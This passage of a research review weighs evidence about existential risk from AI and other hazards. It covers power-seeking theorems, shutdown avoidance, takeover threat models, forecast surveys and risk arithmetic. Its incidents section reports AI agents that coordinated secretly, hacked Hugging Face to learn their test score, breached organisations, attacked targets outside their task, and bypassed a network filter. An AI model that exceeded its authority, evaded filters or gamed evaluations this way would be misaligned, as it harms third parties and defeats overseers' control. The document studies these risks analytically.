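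Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the premises before it. For example, if building aligned agents does turn out to be much harder, the fourth premise is more likely than it looks today, and an estimate that ignores this will be too low. Soares objected to Carlsmith's report partly on these grounds. He thought that people who split an event into many stages tend to give each stage too low a probability and to leave out other routes to the same outcome. A vivid story can cause the opposite error by making each step seem more probable than the evidence warrants.

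Most public disagreement about AI catastrophe concerns steps of this kind. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments and classed 82% as contradictory. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the result suggests that better evidence about individual steps could settle more than further argument about the value of the future.

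### The dispute over instrumental convergence

Carlsmith's third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all tend to seek them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that much follows from this. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for AI takeover depends on the stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would want power so much that, if they succeeded in getting it, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad calls this claim catastrophic goal pursuit and examines the two main ways of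 defending it.

The informal defence is that training often gives systems the wrong goals. Designers may reward something that only resembles what they want. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. A goal can also fail to carry over to new situations, as when an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad agrees that such faults will occur and may escape detection, but he doubts that they will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, since a system that values green tea slightly too highly, for example, is misaligned but harmless.

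He adds that many of the examples come from very simple systems, while language models already understand a lot about morality and what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it refused on the grounds that its aim was to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm.

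The formal defence is a set of theorems by Turner and colleagues, from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define the power of a state s, meaning a situation the agent could be in, as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over all the goals the agent might have. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and a higher γ means the agent values later rewards more. The paper proves that states with more options have at least as much power as states with fewer, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down, which has one outcome, or enter a room with two possible outcomes. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome is in the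 room, so most of the possible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad raises three objections.

- Avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense, but they do not prove it. An agent could keep its options open in order to benefit people or save whales.
- The result depends on how one counts outcomes. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that an agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. By the same theorem, most goals now favour Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same as being switched off, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.
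- Shuffled goals are not the goals that training is likely to produce. There are many ways to harm an old lady at a road crossing and only one or two ways to help her, but this doesn't make an ordinary person likely to harm her.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár partly answer the last objection in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They considered only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and argued that the agent would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They had to assume that the agent's goal is more or less a random choice from these goals, which Thorstad would dispute. GPT-4o's refusal is also weaker evidence than he suggests, because a model can give the right answer about a plan in conversation and then behave differently in a long task if its training rewarded results.

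His standard is also higher than Carlsmith's fourth premise requires, because Carlsmith needs only some misaligned agents to seek power. If a company runs a million copies of a system, even a rare fault may produce a dangerous group. But the other copies could help people stop that group, so weakening the fourth premise this way makes the argument depend more on the fifth.

Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments do not establish catastrophic goal pursuit. This is a good reason to assign lower probabilities to the third and fourth premises, but a much weaker reason to set them to zero. Even the sceptic's estimate of 0.3% is above 0.1% a century, the probable upper limit for natural extinction. Thorstad concludes that doubts about AI risk may make work on poverty, health and climate change more attractive by comparison. They would also make work on pandemics more attractive, since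 they lower the estimated risk from AI without affecting the size of the future or the risk from engineered viruses.

### What the 2026 incidents show

Thorstad's examples of misalignment come mostly from toy environments, but in 2026 there were also cases involving advanced systems and real organisations. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably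 responsible. Hugging Face had made the attack public four days earlier.

Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with the model's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026).

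These cases are good evidence for some of the smaller claims behind Carlsmith's fourth premise. Capable agents sometimes exceed their authority without being told to, they can cooperate in large numbers, and a leading developer may not notice for days. The incidents also count against Thorstad's suggestion that wide knowledge of human morality keeps such faults small. But METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test would score them, which makes this a large-scale version of the agent with the bucket on its head. Seeking access as a means to a score is a limited form of instrumental convergence, and METR's account does not show that the agents were aiming for lasting control over anyone.

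The fifth premise has much less support. Carlsmith set the bar for "high-impact" at more than a trillion dollars of damage, and nothing in 2026 came close. Developers could also still stop their systems. When an agent got around a network filter in September and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI ended the training run, as the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. For a takeover to last, the systems would have to keep running after people tried to shut them down everywhere, and maintain their own power supply and hardware. The rates from hacking tests also don't carry over to ordinary use, because testers give the agents attack tools and sometimes remove their safeguards.

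### Misuse

A threat model for misuse begins with people who want to do enormous harm. They need to use a capable AI system, which they can do if its safeguards fail or they have their own copy. The system has to provide something they lack, such as the expertise to alter a virus. They must then make the virus and release it before anyone stops them, and it has to reach even isolated communities and spread faster than governments can respond. The last few steps are the same as in any model of an engineered pandemic, so analysts can use what they know about laboratories, vaccines and disease surveillance. AI changes how many people can get past the early steps, which makes misuse the AI threat that most resembles Bostrom's easily made bomb.

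Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* rates war as the biggest threat, ahead of terrorism, because new technologies have often been destructive in wars and some destabilising uses of AI seem feasible soon. It also finds that a remedy for one threat can worsen another. For example, closer surveillance may catch a terrorist, but it gives a government powers that it may later abuse. Bostrom's proposal for stronger policing has the same problem.

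### Gradual disempowerment

Humanity could also lose control without an attack or an attempt to seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do this work more cheaply, companies that keep human staff will lose business to those that don't, and governments will face similar pressure from rival states. Wages then become a smaller share of the economy, and the state depends less on its citizens for revenue. With less bargaining power, people find it harder to get laws that would protect their position. Eventually they may be unable to reverse the process or even to meet their basic needs.

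Better alignment would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because it could happen even if each system does exactly what its owner wants. In the terms of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, it resembles overfishing, where many people each do what is best for themselves and together cause a harm that none of them wants. Carlsmith's 5% does not include gradual disempowerment or misuse, so an estimate of total AI risk has to add something for both.

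The weakest step is the claim that the loss would be permanent. People would still own property and vote, at least at first, and they would have time to object because the process takes decades. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the different kinds of influence support each other, so losing economic power makes political power harder to keep. That is plausible, but no society has tested it, and the model doesn't include a point at which recovery becomes impossible.

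### The RAND study and the comparison with other hazards

In 2025 RAND, an American research institute, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the team of three, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and considered three means.

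The team thought that even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Pathogens were a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover, but the team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone. The attacker would still have to deal with communities that isolated themselves. The third means was to heat the planet with industrial gases much more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

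In the pathogen scenario, it matters a great deal whether the hazard can plan. A natural plague cannot pursue people who hide from it, so bunkers, remote islands and food stores can keep e low. An AI system that wanted to kill everyone could search for these refuges. The refuges would still be useful if a system without that aim helped terrorists make a virus, because the virus could not search for survivors. They would not prevent gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence while living at home with plenty of food.

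Vermeer's team found that AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence about concealment, since OpenAI took days to identify its own agents. They offer little evidence about the aim, control of physical systems such as chemical plants, or survival without human support.

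Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that extinction would be much easier after a takeover. A system that already ruled the world could order some people to kill others or to build weapons under a false pretext, and it would not need to hurry. This is a fair criticism of any estimate that treats extinction as a single attack on a world that can still resist. It also makes the takeover the difficult step, which is Carlsmith's fifth premise. The RAND study is of limited use in judging that premise because it examined extinction, not loss of control.

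The study produced no probability, and Vermeer doubts that forecasts of extinction from AI help policymakers much. Astronomers can count asteroids and craters. Past outbreaks, laboratory accidents and false alarms give the rates of some early steps in pandemic and nuclear risk. The 2026 incidents are beginning to provide similar data on AI agents that exceed their authority, but they cannot provide a rate for the later steps. An analyst who guesses 4% for one of those later steps when the true figure is 40% will be wrong about the total by a factor of ten.

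In all three of RAND's scenarios, AI would cause harm through another hazard. Vermeer therefore recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance, which would help whether or not AI was the cause. These measures would do less against a system that gained power through money, software and persuasion, or that was given power by companies and governments.

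AI also differs from most other hazards in how much people want it. Asteroids and lethal viruses offer almost no benefits, so preventing them means giving up little besides money. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution because people care a great deal about its likely benefits, and he thinks they should not give these up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may weigh this differently from someone who puts it at 0.1%. In either case, the benefits make prevention harder. They are the strong incentives in Carlsmith's second premise, and a company or country that holds back has to worry that its rivals will not.

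## How probable each risk is thought to be

Carlsmith got his figure by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a threat model, but most published probabilities are overall judgements. People who compare existential risks rely mainly on three sets of these. Ord gave his own estimates in *The Precipice*. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, forecast several hazards. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its 2023 survey. The next survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio,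 gives the results.

The tournament figures below come from Hadshar, who wrote them up with the Institute. All the figures except Ord's are medians. A dash marks a hazard that the survey left out or for which Hadshar gives no median.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | AI | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war | Natural pandemic | Other natural hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
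| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.0018% | 0.0043% |
| Tournament, AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 3% | – | – | – | – |
| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% | 4% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Tournament, AI experts, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 12% | – | – | – | – |
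| AI Impacts, AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% | – | – | – | – |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | 10% | – | – | – | – |

Ord and the superforecasters come closest to agreeing where there is most evidence. Their figures for nuclear war are nearly the same, and those for asteroids, volcanoes and the like differ by a factor of about two. For AI, Ord's figure is 26 times higher. For engineered pandemics it is 330 times higher, so the widest gap in the table is not about AI at all. (The tournament's funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so the Institute asked about pathogens only in a one-off survey afterwards, without the usual debate.)

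The numbers are also rough, despite their decimal places. When the Institute asked the superforecasters about extinction from all causes, their median was 1%, about twice the sum of the probabilities for the hazards in their row. They may have been allowing for unlisted dangers, but the gap could also arise because medians from separate questions don't have to add up.

### Differences in what people were asked

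Ord's 10% includes AI takeovers that leave a billion people alive, which would not count as extinction in the tournament. Several teams in the tournament argued that AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. One pointed out that about ten thousand people live in uncontacted tribes, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. A forecaster could accept this argument, answer 0.38%, and still think a takeover much more likely. The difference in definitions therefore explains part of the gap between Ord and the superforecasters, though nobody has measured how much.

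AI Impacts uses a definition closer to Ord's but sets no end date in its general question. A catastrophe is at least as likely to happen at some time as by 2100, so AI Impacts' figures should be higher than the tournament's even if everyone held the same beliefs. But a time limit seems to make little difference to the answers. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of three wordings, one of which asked about the next hundred years, and its *FAQ* reports a median of 5% or 10% for each wording in 2023. Perhaps researchers expect any catastrophe to come within a century, or perhaps people asked such a question pick a small round number and pay little attention to the date.

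Whether advanced AI arrives at all makes a bigger difference. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070.

| Extinction risk from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
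| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

(The first row differs from the main table because only some participants answered the later survey.) The superforecasters' estimate rises more than fourfold when they assume AGI, so their optimism in 2022 came largely from doubt that AGI would arrive in time. With another century added, the two groups' estimates differ by little more than a factor of two. The groups seem to disagree at least as much about how soon AI could become dangerous as about how dangerous it would eventually be. But this conclusion rests on answers from fewer than 25 experts, and the later survey did not define extinction.

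Estimates from individual researchers differ even more in the periods they cover and the conditions they assume. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and others then gave their own estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Because the periods and conditions differ, averaging the three would not give a meaningful probability. Even careful reports can change what such estimates mean. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives Hubinger's period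 correctly in the text, but the summary at the top gives it as "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if developers and governments carry on as usual. "Catastrophic" here means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these figures are not directly comparable with those in the main table. COVID-19 passed both thresholds many times over but came nowhere near ending civilisation.

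### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other relevant subjects. They worked through four stages, revising their forecasts in teams and writing down their reasons, and the Institute gave prizes for good written arguments.

The Institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for questions about dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored well if those predictions were close to the actual answers the groups gave. The hope is that people who think carefully about the evidence will reach similar answers, so that predicting a careful group's answer can substitute for predicting the event.

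Participants who scored well on this measure were less worried. The median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% among all AI experts. If reciprocal scoring identifies good forecasters, their lower estimates deserve extra weight. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people, and Hadshar points out that the superforecasters did better mainly because they were better at predicting each other. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, and being able to predict each other's views doesn't show that they can predict what AI will do.

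Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in months of argument with money at stake, though the organisers had expected the two sides to move closer. Koçak and colleagues also report little convergence in a later project on AI, in which small groups of opposing experts worked through their differences for months. If either side had had a decisive argument, somebody would probably have produced it in that time. The remaining disagreement must have rested mostly on judgements that neither side could test, such as how far to trust a chain of reasoning about something that has never happened.

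### Scoring the short-term questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. For that result and three standard tests of language models, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

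The experts' advantage on AI disappears on other subjects, so it doesn't establish that they are also right about extinction. Both groups expected clean technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts made the larger errors. They predicted that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' forecast was 60 times too high and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The experts seem to have expected faster technological progress in general, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

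The Institute also checked whether the people who did best on short-term questions had distinctive views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the track records so far give no reason to prefer either the 0.38% or the 3% estimate.

The errors about AI progress are relevant to the part of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Based on the group's own conditional answers, a superforecaster who now thinks AGI by 2070 is nearly certain should raise their estimate of AI risk from about 0.2% to about 1%. To go higher, they would have to change their mind about what happens after AGI arrives, and results from mathematics contests are little evidence about that.

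### What the estimates are evidence of

The AI figures are the stated beliefs of the people who were asked, not calculations from past frequencies, so their usefulness depends on whether those people had a way of knowing. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed to him "not an unreasonable estimate", but that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

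The case for using the numbers anyway is that governments and donors have to choose what to fund. Anyone who funds vaccine research over AI safety is acting on some view of the two risks, and writing down a number at least lets other people see that view and argue with it. Some forecasters also have track records. In the tournament, both superforecasters and experts were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy further, by about the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth.

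However, those records cover questions that resolve within a few years, and most forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. On extinction, that rule has been right every year so far, and nobody would be alive to record the one time it was wrong. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy is slow in this field and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, goes further, objecting in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be one that people can prove or disprove. This is a good objection to a bare percentage, but it is weaker against a forecast that comes with a threat model, because people can check the early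 steps, as they have begun to do with AI agents that exceed their authority.

Survey estimates of the risk can depend heavily on who answers. At a public event at Harvard University, organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question before the speakers began. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to the kind of person who goes to such an event, along with changes to the wording and the two years between the surveys. The AI Impacts survey has a milder form of the same problem, though nobody knows the net effect. AI Impacts invited almost 20,000 researchers to its 2024 survey and about 10% replied. People who worry about AI may be more willing to respond. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and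 Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of a field may include too many people who are optimistic about its potential, and AI Impacts thinks that staff at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because they now publish less.

The wording of a survey question can greatly change the answers. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could do every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two questions are close to equivalent, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly criticises the extinction question for framing that promotes the idea of extinction. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as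 their main concern in response to an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still think first of deepfakes, though those would be strange priorities for someone who really believed the 10% estimate.

A median also doesn't show how far apart the respondents are. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of researchers in the 2024 survey answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, which he takes to mean that the field cannot agree on anything. The highest answers pulled the mean up to 18.3%, compared with a median of 10%. Someone who treats every respondent as equally likely to be right should use the mean to calculate expected value, which gives almost twice the risk that the median does.

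Finally, respondents may agree on a number because they have seen it elsewhere. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, the typical answer matched the median in the 2024 survey. Language models learn from text that includes many discussions of such surveys, so this is hardly independent confirmation. Human respondents read the same discussions, and the rise in the median from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024 could reflect new evidence about AI or respondents repeating a familiar number.

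### Whether AI ranks first

Ord and the superforecasters disagree about how probable almost every risk is, but both rate AI the most likely cause of the worst outcomes. For Ord, AI is 3 times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe and 100 times as likely as nuclear war. For the superforecasters, AI is 5 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction and 38 times as likely as an engineered pandemic. Hadshar says that the two agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear war and natural hazards, but their ratios of AI to nuclear war differ by a factor of 20. They also disagree about which risk comes second, with Ord ranking engineered pandemics above nuclear war and the superforecasters ranking them the other way round.

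Greaves and MacAskill's inputs made an AI catastrophe 22 times as likely as an extinction-level pandemic, a ratio between Ord's 3 and the superforecasters' 38. The superforecasters' ranking is less secure, because the fifth of them with the best reciprocal scores put AI risk at 0.088%, barely above the whole group's figure for nuclear war. That fifth probably gave lower figures for nuclear war too, though, since forecasters with good reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk in general.

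The AI Impacts surveys cover only AI, so they can't be used to rank it against other risks. The best evidence of how the tournament's experts rank the risks is how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk. Both they and the superforecasters gave AI the largest share. But these allocations reflect views about how much good the money would do and how much others already spend, as well as how probable each risk is.

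The superforecasters ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, but nuclear war as the most likely cause of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. They gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures implies that about one AI catastrophe in six would go on to kill nearly everyone, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54 and one engineered pandemic in 80. This difference is why AI ranks first for extinction. Someone whose main concern is mass death in this century could use the same forecasts to rank nuclear war first.

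## Whether survival now secures a long future

Ord's and the superforecasters' estimates cover roughly one century. Multiplying them by trillions of future lives assumes that if humanity survives this century, it will survive thousands more. Thorstad points out that this assumption is hard to reconcile with a high estimate of risk today. If new technology makes this century dangerous, later centuries may be at least as dangerous, because their technology will be even more powerful. Preventing a catastrophe now would then gain humanity a few more centuries on average, not a billion years.

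### A danger that never falls

Thorstad develops this objection in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model by Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

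The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survivors get the value of this century plus the expected value of all later ones, which together come to v ÷ r. The project is therefore worth

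f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

If the risk is the same every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds an average of a tenth of a century to the future, whether the risk is high or low. With a 20% risk, the cut gives people a 2-point better chance of a future that lasts five centuries on average. With a 2% risk, the chance improves by only 0.2 points, but that future lasts fifty centuries on average. Removing this century's risk completely would add just one century in either case.

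A project that removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk is less valuable when the risk is high. Removing one point is worth 0.05 centuries when the risk is 20% and 0.5 when it is 2%. People who argue that existential risk is high may therefore be weakening the case for reducing it, and sceptics may be strengthening that case. But a point may be much easier to remove from a 20% risk than from a 2% one, which would partly offset this difference.

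Thorstad also tries more favourable assumptions. If the project lowered the risk by a tenth in every future century, the gain would be only about 0.56 centuries, because people would still face an 18% risk every century. If each century were better than the last, the gain would depend on how fast value grew. If value rose in proportion to the number of centuries, a one-tenth cut in this century's 20% risk would be worth half as much as the present century. If value rose as the square of that number, the cut would be worth 4.5 times the present century. At a risk of 0.2% per century, a one-tenth cut would be worth 50 times the present century in the first case and nearly 50,000 times in the second.

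Exponential growth would overturn the result. If the value of a century rose by 25% every century forever, the expected value of the future would be infinite even at 20% risk per century, because each century would add the same expected value (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Thorstad considers permanent exponential growth implausible. He calculates that if income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries.

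At ten billion lives per century, a tenth of a century still amounts to a billion lives. Thorstad denies only that the gain is astronomical, and he accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough for its benefits to people alive today to justify it.

### A danger that passes

The assumption that would restore the astronomical value is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level. The name comes from a phrase used by the astronomer Carl Sagan.

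A project that cuts a 20% risk this century by a tenth, to 18%, raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. If the risk stays at 20% in each later century, the expected gain is 0.1 centuries, as before. If AI stops being a danger after this century but other risks keep the level at 1%, survivors can expect 100 centuries, and the gain is 2. If the total risk falls to 0.01%, survivors can expect 10,000 centuries, and the gain is 200. The project is therefore worth 2,000 times more in the safest of these cases than in the most dangerous.

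Thorstad also calculates the same project's gain if the 20% risk lasts for more than one century. The table gives the gain in centuries of value. The one-century column follows from his formula.

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
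| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

A long period of danger ruins the project's value because humanity probably won't survive it. At a 20% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving twenty centuries is about 1.2%. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time that remains.

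The risk level in the bottom row would also be hard to achieve. Ord estimates the risk from all natural hazards together at about 0.01% a century, so people could reach that level on Earth only by removing practically every danger of their own making and keeping those dangers away. If the risk went back up to 20% for just one century in every fifty, survivors could expect about 250 centuries instead of 10,000, and the project would be worth about 5 instead of 200.

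### Three alleged mistakes

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that well-known calculations overstate the value of reducing risk because they confuse cumulative with period risk, ignore background risk, or assume too large a population.

Period risk is the probability of catastrophe within one period, such as a century. Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one catastrophe over many periods. If the period risk is always r, the cumulative risk over n centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^n. Thorstad argues that Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives for a millionth of a percentage point is right only for a cut in cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For people to have even that small a chance (10^−8) of surviving ten million centuries,

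(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^−8

which makes r about 1.8 in a million. (The working paper prints 1.6 in a million, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) What seems like a minute reduction would therefore require people to lower a 20% risk by a factor of about 100,000 and hold it there in every century.

No generation can keep the average risk low enough alone. If people today run a 10% risk and the average per generation has to be one in a million, about a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. Each of them would be tempted to leave the sacrifice to others.

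Bostrom's figure is still correct if surviving this century would make survival for the rest of the billion years nearly certain. If the chance of that is 1%, his estimate falls from a hundred million lives to one million. So the disagreement is about how likely lasting safety is, and the distinction between period and cumulative risk cannot settle that.

Background risk is the existential risk that remains from all sources other than the one being reduced. Thorstad's example is the same 2017 paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that Greaves and MacAskill used for pandemics. They calculate the cost of saving one year of life as

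C ÷ (N × L × R)

C is the $250 billion cost of the programme. N is the expected number of extinction-level biological catastrophes per century, L is the number of future life-years that one would destroy, and R is the fraction of the risk that the programme removes, which they set at 1%. For L they assume ten billion people living for a million years, or 10^16 life-years. They estimate N in three ways. The third estimate is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 7,000, which gives a cost of $18 to $50 per life-year. For comparison, Thorstad uses about $100 per life-year for the best work on global health.

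| Assumptions, using the third estimate of N | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| Humanity lasts a million years unless this catastrophe happens | $18–50 |
| Total risk is 20% a century; programme lowers biological risk in every century | $7,100–20,000 |
| Total risk is 20% a century; programme lowers biological risk in this century only | $35,000–100,000 |
| Total risk is 1% a century; programme lowers biological risk in this century only | $1,800–5,000 |

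A million years is 10,000 centuries. At a 20% risk per century, people who survive this century can expect only five more, which is 2,000 times fewer, so each life-year costs 2,000 times more. If the programme protected people in all five, each life-year would cost a fifth as much, which gives the second row. The calculation is sound, but all the increase comes from assuming that the 20% risk never falls.

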